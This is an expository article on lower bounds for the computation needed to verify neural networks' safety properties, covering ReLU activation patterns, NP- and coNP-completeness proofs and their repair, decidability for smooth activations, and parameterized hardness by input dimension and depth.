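# Lower bounds on the computation needed to verify a neural network's safety at inference time

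## What is being verified, and what is a lower bound?

Neural network verification means proving that a network's outputs meet a stated condition for a stated set of inputs. Engineers do most of this work before a network goes into service, but some checks have to run during use, on each input as it arrives, which makes every answer slower and more expensive. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, uses lower bounds to limit how little computation such checks can use. A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm for a problem, including those nobody has invented yet, needs at least a certain amount of some resource.

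### The network and the cost of running it

A feedforward neural network is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, sums the products, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum plus the constant. A unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern for a given input is the list of which units are on and which are off. The last layer usually outputs z unchanged.

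*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example with two inputs and three hidden units. The network computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which always equals the larger of the two inputs. Bollig then keeps the wiring and changes the weights to values such as 0.33 and 1.13. The new network returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so on these three runs it appears to approximate the maximum. But on (−10, −10), all three hidden units output 0 and the network returns 0.07, where the maximum is −10. The first three runs did not reveal this error, which is why we want proofs that cover whole sets of inputs.

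A forward pass is one run of the network on one input. Take a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with 784 inputs (an image of 28 by 28 pixels), 256 hidden ReLU units and 10 outputs, one per digit. Each hidden unit multiplies all 784 inputs by its own weights, which makes 784 × 256 = 200,704 multiplications. The output layer adds 256 × 10 = 2,560, for a total of 203,264. There are about as many additions, and the 256 comparisons with zero are negligible, so the number of multiplications is a fair measure of the total computation. Because networks differ enormously in size, the forward pass is the most convenient unit for measuring the computation a check requires. A check that takes 2,000 forward passes is a large overhead for a network of any size.

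### Three kinds of check

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) expresses a safety property as an implication that if the input x is in a set X of permitted inputs, then the output f(x) is in a set Y of permitted outputs. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If the property for Bollig's second network is "within 1 of the maximum, for all inputs between −10 and 100", then (−10, −10) is a counterexample.

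Verification can cover only properties that someone can write down as X and Y. Bollig remarks that defining mathematically which pictures show a dog is so hard that anyone who managed it would probably not need the network. People can state, however, that small changes to a picture must not change its label, or that a loan decision must not depend on the applicant's gender.

In a point check, X contains only the input that has just arrived, and the question is whether its output lies in Y. A program that runs this check while the model is in use is called a monitor. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) mentions a scheme of this type, which drops any output that breaks the specification and falls back on conventional software. The paper also notes that the scheme needs a known constraint on outputs, which image classification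 lacks. Whether "7" is the right answer depends on the image, so it can't be checked with a rule about outputs alone.

In a neighbourhood check, X contains every input within a set distance of the one that arrived, and for a classifier Y contains the outputs that give the same label the top score. The check is usually meant to guard against an attacker who may have altered the input slightly on its way. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) points out that the defender sees only the altered input, so the neighbourhood has to include every clean input it may have come from. This makes no difference with distances between images, but with text, if the attacker can insert words, the check has to cover deletions. The system can safely use a prediction that passes, and it abstains otherwise. However, passing guarantees only that the prediction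 is stable. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a model which is confidently wrong about an input can earn a certificate that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

In an all-inputs check, X is the whole permitted range, as when a steering network must keep its command between −30 and 30 degrees for every reading its sensors can return. Mathematically, this is the neighbourhood check with a larger X. In the worst case a small X is no easier to check than a large one, because suitable weights in the first layer can stretch a tiny box of inputs into a large one. The annual competition for verification tools treats both checks alike. The report on its 2025 edition, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), defines an instance as a network, a condition on inputs and outputs,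 and a timeout, and gives the example of a digit classifier with one image and one distance.

The big difference is when the checks run and how often. Point checks and neighbourhood checks run at inference time, once per input, while an all-inputs check usually runs once per version of the network, before deployment. A proof that takes 24 hours, spread over 100 million later queries, adds less than a millisecond to each. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues ran an exact neighbourhood check on a network of only 100 units, it took 11 seconds on average per call, and a system using it would add that delay to every input.

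Some methods move part of the neighbourhood check's cost to the time before deployment. They rely on a Lipschitz constant L, a number that limits how far the network's scores can move per unit of change in the input. Brau and colleagues state the resulting guarantee: with ordinary Euclidean distance, no change shorter than

(top score − second score) / (L√2)

can alter the label. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.5 between the two highest scores, the safe radius is about 0.35. The scores come out of the forward pass anyway, so once L is known the check costs one forward pass and a division. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports about 8 milliseconds to certify each output, whatever the size of the model, after a single computation of the bounds. At the expensive end is randomized smoothing, which reruns the network on many noisy copies of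 the input and takes a vote. Zargarbashi and colleagues put it at 2,000 forward passes per image in their main experiment. On the small digit network that would come to some 407 million multiplications per input.

### Soundness and completeness

A sound verifier never calls an unsafe network safe. A complete verifier always answers "safe" or "unsafe", never "unknown". Achieving only one of these properties takes almost no computation, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "safe" is complete. Lower bounds on exact verification therefore apply only to verifiers that are both sound and complete, and practical tools avoid them by giving up some soundness or some completeness.

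Giving up completeness is the usual choice. The Lipschitz check, for example, certifies only a tiny radius when the gap between the scores is small or the known value of L is too high, even though the true radius may be large. The size of this loss varies widely. On their 100-unit network, Liu and colleagues cut the time per call from 11 seconds to under one by using an incomplete verifier, and the radii it certified, excluding zeros, were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones. On a larger convolutional network they could not measure the loss, because several days of computation did not produce the exact radii.

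Zargarbashi and colleagues loosen soundness instead. They tune a test that takes little compute on sample inputs so that, on average over future inputs, it has at most a 5% chance of approving a prediction that an attacker has flipped. For ImageNet images, the certification step falls from 1,950 forward passes to one (choosing the label takes another 50), while the share of images certified falls from 70% to 56%. The guarantee no longer holds for any single input, so whether it is acceptable depends on how much harm one wrong approval would do.

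### What a lower bound claims

A lower bound of T(n) steps means that for every correct algorithm there are instances, at arbitrarily large sizes n, on which that algorithm takes at least T(n) steps. Proving a lower bound therefore requires an argument that covers all algorithms, whereas one fast algorithm is enough to show that a problem can be solved quickly.

A lower bound of this type describes how the computation needed for verification grows over a family of networks of increasing size. It can't prove that a particular network is hard to verify, because for one fixed network and one fixed property, a program that just prints the correct answer, "safe" or "unsafe", takes one step. That program exists even if nobody knows which answer is correct. The bound also depends on what is allowed to grow. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that the search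 for a counterexample takes only polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the size such as n² or n³, if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit while everything else grows. With k such units there are at most 2^k activation patterns to try, which is a constant when k is fixed. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLU units and not from the weighted sums between them.

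### Complexity classes and the assumptions behind the bounds

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by the resource that suffices to solve them.

| Class | What it limits |
|---|---|
| P | The time to find the answer: polynomial |
| NP | The time to confirm a "yes", given the right evidence: polynomial |
| coNP | The time to confirm a "no", given the right evidence: polynomial |
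| PSPACE | The memory: polynomial, with no limit on time |
| EXPSPACE | The memory: exponential, for example 2^n cells |

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is a problem in NP, because anyone can confirm a proposed counterexample with one forward pass. Deciding whether the network is safe is the same problem with yes and no exchanged, so it belongs to coNP. The literature therefore describes the same difficulty in two ways. Sälzer and Lange show that searching for an input with a specified kind of output is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem in NP, while Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, lists verifying such a property as coNP-complete. Wurm also cites work by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer in which verification becomes PSPACE-complete when the network computes with numbers of limited width, as real hardware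 does, and the property is a statement about their bits.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, these lie inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside EXPSPACE. EXPSPACE is provably larger than PSPACE, so there is an unconditional lower bound for any problem as hard as everything in EXPSPACE: it needs more than polynomial memory. No one has proved that NP, or even PSPACE, is larger than P. Showing that a problem is among the hardest in NP therefore gives only a conditional lower bound, one that holds if some unproved assumption is true.

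Most conditional bounds on verification depend on at least one of three assumptions. Two of these concern satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the n variables of a logical formula made of clauses can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. In 3-SAT, each clause has at most three terms.

- P ≠ NP: some problem in NP has no polynomial-time algorithm.
- The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH): for some constant δ > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case.
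- The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH): for every base below 2, say 1.99, there is a clause length at which no algorithm solves satisfiability in 1.99^n steps.

SETH implies ETH, and ETH implies P ≠ NP. A lower bound that assumes only P ≠ NP is therefore the safest, but also the least informative, because it rules out only polynomial time. A running time of n^(log₂ n) would still be possible. At n = 100 that is about 2 × 10¹³ steps, which a computer can manage, compared with roughly 10³⁰ for 2^n. Papers on verification tools often overlook the difference between ruling out polynomial time and proving that exponential time is necessary. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), for instance, concludes directly from NP-completeness that a complete verifier must use a search that is exponential in the worst case. This is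 true of existing tools, but extending the claim to all possible tools requires ETH or a similar assumption.

### Worst case and typical case

All of these classes describe the worst case. A problem can be NP-complete even if nearly every instance in practice is easy, and the hard networks in the proofs were constructed from logical formulas, not trained. They might be hard only because their weights are unnaturally precise, in which case a little noise would make them easy.

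Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tests that suspicion. An adversary picks a network, random noise shifts each weight and constant independently, and the running time is averaged over the noise. Soltanalian proves that no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every starting network, unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. The result holds even for networks with a single hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, with noise that has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005. The hardness therefore does not depend on perfect alignment. But the adversary still chooses the starting network, and Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

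Proving that typical instances are hard requires a different kind of proof, usually from cryptography. Wurm draws this contrast for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that a supplier plants in a network during training. Wurm's theorem puts the detection of certain triggers one level above NP and coNP in the worst case, but many instances could still be easy. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir construct backdoors that no efficient detector can find, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their result applies to the networks they construct and does not establish the worst-case complexity of detection.

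The distinction matters for practical conclusions. Brau and colleagues infer from NP-completeness that complete verification cannot be used in real time on networks of interesting size. They may well be right, but NP-completeness cannot establish this, because it is not a result about any particular network or the inputs a deployed system receives. The measured time of 11 seconds for 100 units is better evidence, though it comes from a single tool on a 2020 desktop computer.

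### Why time, delay and memory need separate bounds

So far, "cost" has meant the total number of operations, which complexity theorists call work and which determines the bill for hardware and electricity. A user at inference time cares more about the wait, which depends on the span, the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. In the digit network, separate processors can compute all 256 hidden units at once, but they cannot start on the ten outputs until the hidden units are finished. Extra processors shorten the wait, down to the span at best, but do not reduce the work. A lower bound on work therefore does not prove that the user must wait long.

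A large lower bound on time does not imply a large lower bound on memory. A verifier for the digit network could go through all 2²⁵⁶ activation patterns, about 10⁷⁷ of them, one after another. This would take hopelessly long but need little memory, since a 256-bit counter is enough to keep track of its place. A lower bound on memory does imply one on time for a single processor, because a program that must fill M memory cells needs at least M steps to do so. But many processors can fill many cells at once, so even a proven need for enormous memory gives no comparable lower bound on the waiting time. In practice, memory is also a hard limit, because a search that needs more than its machine has will fail however much time remains. The machines available to the teams that Kaulen and colleagues evaluated had between 61 and 256 gigabytes of main memory.

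## Why is checking every input hard?

Checking every input is hard because of the number of activation patterns, not the infinite number of inputs. Within one pattern, the network is a linear function, which a computer can check quickly. A verifier could try every pattern, but could a cleverer one always avoid doing so? The standard answer is the 2017 NP-completeness theorem, which shows that no sound and complete verifier always runs in polynomial time unless P = NP.

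### The original proof and its repair

Proving that a problem is NP-complete requires showing that it is in NP and that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Guy Katz and colleagues claimed both in 2017, in the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early exact verifier for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found mistakes in both parts of the proof. They saw no reason to doubt the theorem and gave new arguments for it.

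Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is in NP because one can guess a counterexample and confirm it with one forward pass. But a counterexample is a list of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. The argument works only if, whenever counterexamples exist, at least one is short enough to confirm in polynomial time, and the paper did not prove this.

The mistake in the hardness half was in a small component that was supposed to keep the network's inputs close to 0 or 1. Ruan and colleagues later published another proof, in which every negative number stands for "false". That proof also fails, because −3 and −1 would both mean "false", but adding 2 makes only −1 positive. Katz and colleagues corrected their hardness proof in an extended version of the paper, but according to Sälzer and Lange, the gap in the other half remained.

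### Guessing the activation pattern

Sälzer and Lange close this gap by guessing the activation pattern instead of the input. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the ReLU function disappears from the problem. For a unit with weighted sum z,

- "on" means that z ≥ 0 and the unit outputs z;
- "off" means that z ≤ 0 and the unit outputs 0.

These conditions are linear. If linear inequalities also describe the permitted inputs and the unsafe outputs, the remaining problem is a linear program, which means finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time. A pattern for k units is only k bits long and can be checked in polynomial time, so it is the kind of short evidence that membership in NP requires.

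Bollig's faulty maximum network shows how this works. Its three hidden units compute the weighted sums 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂, −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂ and 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂, and the last layer adds the constant 0.07. The property was that the output stays within 1 of the larger input, for inputs between −10 and 100. Suppose we guess that all three units are off. Then each sum must be at most 0, and the output is 0.07. This output is too high if 0.07 > x₁ + 1 and 0.07 > x₂ + 1. These conditions and the bounds on the inputs form a linear program in two unknowns. Maximizing the error gives the input (−10, −10), where the output is 10.07 above the larger input. This counterexample disproves the property, so we don't need to check the other seven on/off patterns.

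Maximizing the error also lets us handle strict inequalities, which linear programs do not allow, because we can check afterwards that the maximum exceeds 1. The property can contain an "or", because the guess can include which alternative holds.

The same argument repairs the original proof. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length in digits is polynomial in the length of the program. Sälzer and Lange conclude that every unsafe network has a counterexample of polynomial length, so the original method of guessing an input and running the network on it works.

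Wurm points out that this half of the theorem follows from an older result. A formula that only adds unknowns and multiplies them by constants can describe a ReLU network and the values of all its units. Eduardo Sontag classified the difficulty of deciding statements about such formulas in 1985, and the question "is there an input such that ...?" is the simplest case. The proof depends on the unknowns being inputs. If the weights are unknown too, for example because a memory fault may have changed them, the formula multiplies unknowns by each other. Wurm proves that verification is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for networks without ReLU units. That problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and probably harder.

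### Turning a formula into a network

The hardness proof converts a 3-SAT formula, in polynomial time, into a network that has a counterexample exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. A polynomial-time verifier could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

Take the formula (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃). The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause with the terms a, b and c becomes

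1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. In the second clause, for instance, a + b + c is (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) + x₃. The network adds up the values of the clauses, so for inputs of 0 and 1 its output is the number of satisfied clauses. We label an output of 2 "unsafe" and ask the verifier whether the network can produce it.

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | First clause | Second clause | Output |
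|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (½, ½, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last row is a problem because the network accepts any real numbers, and in each clause two half-true terms add up to one true term. This doesn't change the answer here, because (1, 0, 0) satisfies the formula anyway. But if every input is ½, the terms of every clause add up to 1½, so every clause counts as satisfied, whatever the formula is. The verifier would report a counterexample even for formulas that no assignment satisfies.

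The description of the permitted inputs can't exclude these values, because any linear inequality that holds at both 0 and 1 also holds everywhere in between. The restriction therefore has to be part of the network. Sälzer and Lange attach two extra ReLU units to each input, which together compute

g(x) = ½ − ReLU(½ − x) − ReLU(x − ½).

(They print it with the opposite sign, which doesn't change where it is zero.) The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between x and ½. For x between 0 and 1, g(x) is therefore the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. It is ¼ at x = ¼ and ½ at x = ½, and it is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. An output now counts as unsafe only if g is 0 for every entry of the input and the sum of the clauses equals the number of clauses. The input (½, ½, 0) no longer produces an unsafe output, because g is ½ for its first two entries.

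The component in the 2017 proof looked similar. It computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for some small ε, and an input passed if the result was between 0 and ε. With ε = 0.1, the result is 0.1 at x = 0 and at x = 1, so both pass, as intended. But the result is 0 at x = ½, so that passes too. Every number between 0 and 1 passes, so setting all inputs to ½ would have produced a false counterexample for every formula.

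### How simple can a hard network be?

Sälzer and Lange go on to merge everything into a single hidden layer and a single output. For n variables and m clauses, the output is

y = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − aⱼ − bⱼ − cⱼ),

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. For inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum is never negative and is zero only if every clause holds. So y reaches n/2 exactly at the satisfying assignments. In the example, n/2 is 1.5. The output is 1.5 at (1, 0, 0) but only 0.5 at (0, 0, 0) and at (½, ½, 0). Proving that one output of a network with one hidden layer stays below a threshold is therefore already hard in the worst case.

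The same paper proves that verification also stays NP-hard when no unit has more than two non-zero incoming weights, and when every weight and constant is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, whichever two numbers we choose. Convolutional networks are no easier to verify, because their layers consist of the same kind of unit. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verification is NP-complete even for narrow networks with four units per layer and four inputs between 0 and 1. The proof stacks many copies of a block that simulates a computing machine, so that extra layers represent extra running time.

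The one-layer network does have a suspicious feature. It separates satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas by whether y reaches n/2 exactly, and a tiny change in the weights could upset that. Wurm builds a network that avoids the exact test. For each variable, one pair of ReLU units computes

2 ReLU(x − ½) − 2 ReLU(x − 1),

which is 0 up to x = ½, rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. This is the value of "x". A mirror-image pair computes the value of "not x", which is 1 for x ≤ 0 and falls to 0 at x = ½. An input of ½ now makes neither term true, and (½, ½, 0) scores 0 instead of 2. Wurm proves that no real input scores higher than the 0–1 input we get by rounding it. The highest possible score is therefore m if the formula is satisfiable and at most m − 1 if it isn't, and any threshold between these values tells the two cases apart.

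Soltanalian uses the same idea to prove that random noise in the weights does not make verification easy. The proof uses four ReLU units per clause, and rounding an input never lowers the score. The gap between the two cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses m, and the noise closes it with probability at most e^(−m/8), which is about four in a million for 100 clauses.

### Why "unsafe" is easier to prove than "safe"

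If a verifier finds a network unsafe, it can output a counterexample, which one forward pass confirms. For the small digit network, the counterexample is a list of 784 numbers. A verdict of "safe" is harder to confirm because it must hold for every activation pattern.

If every safe network had a polynomial-length certificate checkable in polynomial time, then the safety question, which is coNP-complete, would be in NP, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but no one has proved it. Assuming NP ≠ coNP is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, because P = NP would imply NP = coNP.

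The theorem allows short certificates for particular networks. Bollig's correct maximum network has one. For every number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so the network's output ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) simplifies to ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. This one-line proof covers all inputs. A Lipschitz constant can also be a short certificate when it is small enough. But we can't expect any one type of certificate to be short for every safe network.

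Trial and error can prove a network unsafe by finding one input that breaks it, but even a million failed attempts do not prove it safe. If an exact verifier runs out of time, the user does not know whether the network is safe but the proof is long, or unsafe but a counterexample is hard to find.

The asymmetry extends beyond simple output limits. Wurm proves coNP-completeness for three further properties of ReLU networks:

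- monotonicity, where raising an input must never lower the output;
- counterfactual fairness, where changing a protected attribute must not change the decision;
- non-interference, where the output must not depend on a private part of the input.

In each case, a single pair of inputs can refute the property. To show that a backdoor trigger works, however, one must exhibit the trigger and then check that it works on every relevant input. Wurm concludes that even with a perfect robustness verifier, one could not find such triggers in a polynomial number of calls to it, unless the complexity classes above NP collapse into one another.

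### Smooth activation functions

An exact verifier at least exists for ReLU networks, because it can check the finite list of patterns one by one. Networks with smooth activation functions have no such list. Two common smooth activation functions are the sigmoid, σ(z) = e^z / (e^z + 1), which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which has a similar shape but runs from −1 to 1.

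Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connect these networks with a question that the logician Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides whether any statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison is true. He asked whether one still exists when the statements may also contain the exponential function, and nobody knows the answer. A problem is decidable if some algorithm always reaches the correct answer in finite time. Isac and colleagues prove that verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU units, where NLReLU(z) = ln(ReLU(z) + 1), is decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

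One direction is a simple translation. A sigmoid unit with weighted sum z and output y becomes the equation (e^z + 1)·y = e^z, which Tarski's language can express. The other direction is harder, because it has to produce multiplication and exponentials from networks that only add numbers and multiply them by constants. The key is an identity that holds for x between 0 and 1:

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

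The inverse functions are available because a verification question can fix a unit's output and leave its input as the unknown. Logarithms then give multiplication, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, and exponentials, because y = e^x means that x = ln y. Isac and colleagues complete the proof with an earlier theorem by Macintyre and Wilkie, which lets them replace a statement with any mixture of "for all" and "there is" by one that uses only "there is", the form a search for counterexamples takes.

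This result shows that anyone who finds an exact verifier for these networks will also have solved Tarski's problem. It does not show that no such verifier exists, so it is not a lower bound in the usual sense. It also depends on NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh units, we know that verification is decidable if the answer to Tarski's problem is yes, but we don't know whether the reverse holds. *Verisig* (2018) notes that the answer would be yes if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer. Bollig's notes of 2026 still list Tarski's problem as open, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* says the exact complexity class for smooth functions is still being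 researched.

The obstacle comes from demanding an exact answer even when an output just touches the limit. Isac and colleagues cite a result that the problem is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks if the verifier may err when the output is within some ε of the limit. The undecidability question also concerns ideal real numbers, whereas a computer works with only finitely many numbers.

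### What NP-completeness leaves open

NP-completeness does not determine the exponent in a verifier's running time. Trying every pattern takes up to 2^k linear programs for k ReLU units, but a verifier that needs only 1.1^k would also be consistent with the theorem. For the 256 hidden units of the digit network, 2^k is about 10⁷⁷ linear programs, while 1.1^k is about 4 × 10¹⁰, which a large computer could solve. ETH does give a lower bound on the exponent, but the bound gets weaker the more the reduction enlarges the problem. The one-layer construction has 2n + m units, so a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with 600 units. If such formulas need 2^(100δ) steps, the same bound in terms of the network's k units is only 2^(δk/6). How the running time depends on the number of inputs and layers is a separate question.

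The theorem also doesn't describe the networks that people train. Sälzer and Lange's theorems support the claim that limiting the depth, the number of connections or the set of weights is not enough to make verification easy. They infer that useful classes of networks with polynomial-time verification are unlikely to exist, but this goes further than their theorems, because trained networks might have some other feature that makes verification easy.

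The difficulty may depend on how many units can switch between on and off over the permitted inputs. A unit that stays on computes a weighted sum, and one that stays off outputs zero, so neither adds to the number of on/off patterns. If only 10 of the 256 units in the digit network can switch within a given neighbourhood, checking that neighbourhood takes at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 linear programs. If 100 can switch, the limit is about 10³⁰. Only measurements can show which figure is closer for a trained network.

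## How fast does the cost grow with input dimension and layers?

If a network's input dimension d (its number of inputs) is small, most of the 2^k on/off patterns of its k ReLU units never occur. In Bollig's faulty maximum network, each of the three hidden units switches along a straight line through the origin. These three lines cut the plane of inputs into six wedges, so two of the eight patterns are impossible. For example, if the second and third units are on, the first must be on too. A verifier can save work by skipping the impossible patterns, and the amount it saves depends on d.

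### Counting linear regions

A linear region is a set of inputs that share an activation pattern, so one linear program can check a limit on the output there. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches where its weighted sum is zero. This is a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane in general. The hyperplanes of n units cut the input space into at most

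1 + n + C(n, 2) + ... + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. For 100 units, that makes 5,051 regions with two inputs, 166,751 with three and about 2 × 10¹³ with ten. The number of conceivable patterns is about 10³⁰ in all three cases.

For a fixed number of inputs d, the number of regions grows roughly like n^d/d!, which is polynomial in the number of units n. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, used this to prove that verifying a network with one hidden layer takes time polynomial in n when d is fixed. To find which of the 2^n patterns belong to real regions without trying them all, their verifier uses an older algorithm by Avis and Fukuda.

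A verifier can also list corner points instead of regions. If the permitted inputs form a box, the output is largest at a point where d hyperplanes or faces of the box meet. Soltanalian used this method to find the exact maximum of small networks with 32 hidden units and three inputs. The 32 planes and six faces make 8,436 possible triples, compared with 4.3 billion patterns.

### Listing the regions layer by layer

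With more hidden layers, the regions multiply. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe an algorithm that lists them all. It starts with a single region, the whole input space, and goes through the hidden layers in order. For every region found so far, it takes these steps:

1. Write the weighted sum of each unit in the next layer as a linear function of the network's inputs. This is possible because all earlier layers are linear on the region.
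2. List the cells into which the hyperplanes of these units cut the space.
3. Intersect each cell with the region, discard the intersections that are empty or flat, and store the others with their new linear functions.

After the last hidden layer, the verifier solves one linear program for each region and each condition on the output.

Each hidden layer of n units multiplies the number of regions by at most about n^d. A network with L layers has L − 1 hidden layers, because L also counts the output layer. (This L has nothing to do with the Lipschitz constant.) The running time is therefore n^((L−1)d) times a polynomial in N, the number of bits needed to write down the network and the property. For hidden layers of 100 units, the first factor is:

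| Layers | d = 3 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| L = 2 (one hidden layer) | 10⁶ | 10²⁰ |
| L = 3 | 10¹² | 10⁴⁰ |
| L = 4 | 10¹⁸ | 10⁶⁰ |

These figures are upper limits, and the formula leaves out the division by d!. With one hidden layer and three inputs, for instance, the true maximum is 166,751 regions, not a million. The formula is useless for networks with many inputs. A hidden layer of 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ = 256³² patterns, so n^d exceeds the number of patterns when there are more than 32 inputs, and the digit network has 784. Listing regions is realistic for a small controller with a handful of sensors, but not for an image classifier.

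### Fixed-parameter tractability

A running time of n^d is polynomial for every fixed d, but the exponent grows with each additional input. A running time such as 2^d · n² would be much better, because the exponent of n is the same for every d. At n = 100 and d = 10, this is about 10⁷ instead of 10²⁰, and doubling the width would multiply the time by 4 instead of 1,024. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) · N^c, where c is a constant and f can be any function of d, however fast it grows.

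Complexity theorists use W-hardness to argue that no such algorithm exists, much as they use NP-hardness to argue that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. The standard example of a hard problem is finding a clique, a group of k nodes in a graph in which every two nodes share an edge. Trying every group of k nodes in a graph with n nodes takes roughly n^k steps, and nobody knows an algorithm that takes f(k) · n^c. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give us one for clique and for every other problem in the class W[1]. The classes W[2], W[3] and so on each contain the one before, and most complexity theorists believe each is strictly larger. No one has proved that W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable, but this follows from ETH.

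Froese and colleagues consider one of the simplest safety properties, that a network's single output is never positive. They prove that searching for a counterexample is W[L−1]-hard with respect to the input dimension d for networks with L layers. The search is W[1]-hard even with a single hidden layer, so we can't expect any exact verifier to keep d out of the exponent. Each additional layer moves the problem up one class, because it lets the network evaluate one more round of "and" or "or" in a logical formula.

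### Using a verifier to find a clique

The proof for one hidden layer starts from multicoloured clique, a variant of the clique problem. Every node has one of k colours, and the task is to find a clique with exactly one node of each colour. Froese and colleagues convert the graph into a network with k inputs, one per colour. Each input's value is meant to represent a node of that colour.

Take three colours with two nodes each, and number the nodes as follows:

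| Colour | Numbers of its nodes |
|---|---|
| Red | 1 and 2 |
| Green | 4 and 8 |
| Blue | 13 and 21 |

These numbers form a Sidon set, meaning no two pairs have the same sum, so the sum of two nodes' numbers identifies the pair. Using 1 and 2 for red and 3 and 4 for green would fail, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3.

For each node, three ReLU units compute a narrow spike. If the node has the number w, the spike is

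ReLU(8(x − w) + 1) − ReLU(16(x − w)) + ReLU(8(x − w) − 1).

The spike is 1 at x = w, falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8 on either side and stays at 0 beyond that. Three more units per edge compute a similar spike for the sum of two inputs. For an edge between nodes 1 and 8, that spike is 1 when the red and green inputs add up to 9, and it falls to 0 when their sum is 1/4 away from 9. The network's output is the sum of all the spikes.

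Suppose the graph has edges between nodes 1 and 8, 8 and 21, and 1 and 21. These nodes form a clique, and the input (1, 8, 21) scores 3 for the nodes and 3 for the edges, 6 in total. If we delete the edge between 1 and 21, the same input scores 5.

No other input can then do better. At most one node spike for each colour and one edge spike for each pair of colours can be positive at a time. That allows at most six positive spikes, each of height at most 1, so a total above 5 requires all six. Each input must then lie within 1/8 of some node's number, so each sum of two inputs lies within 1/4 of the sum of their nodes' numbers. Different pairs of nodes have different whole-number sums, so only the edge spike for those two nodes can be positive there. All three edges must therefore exist, so the three nodes form a clique.

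For k colours, the maximum output is k + k(k−1)/2 if the graph has a clique with one node of each colour, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. A verifier that can decide whether the output ever exceeds 5 can therefore decide whether our three-coloured graph has such a clique.

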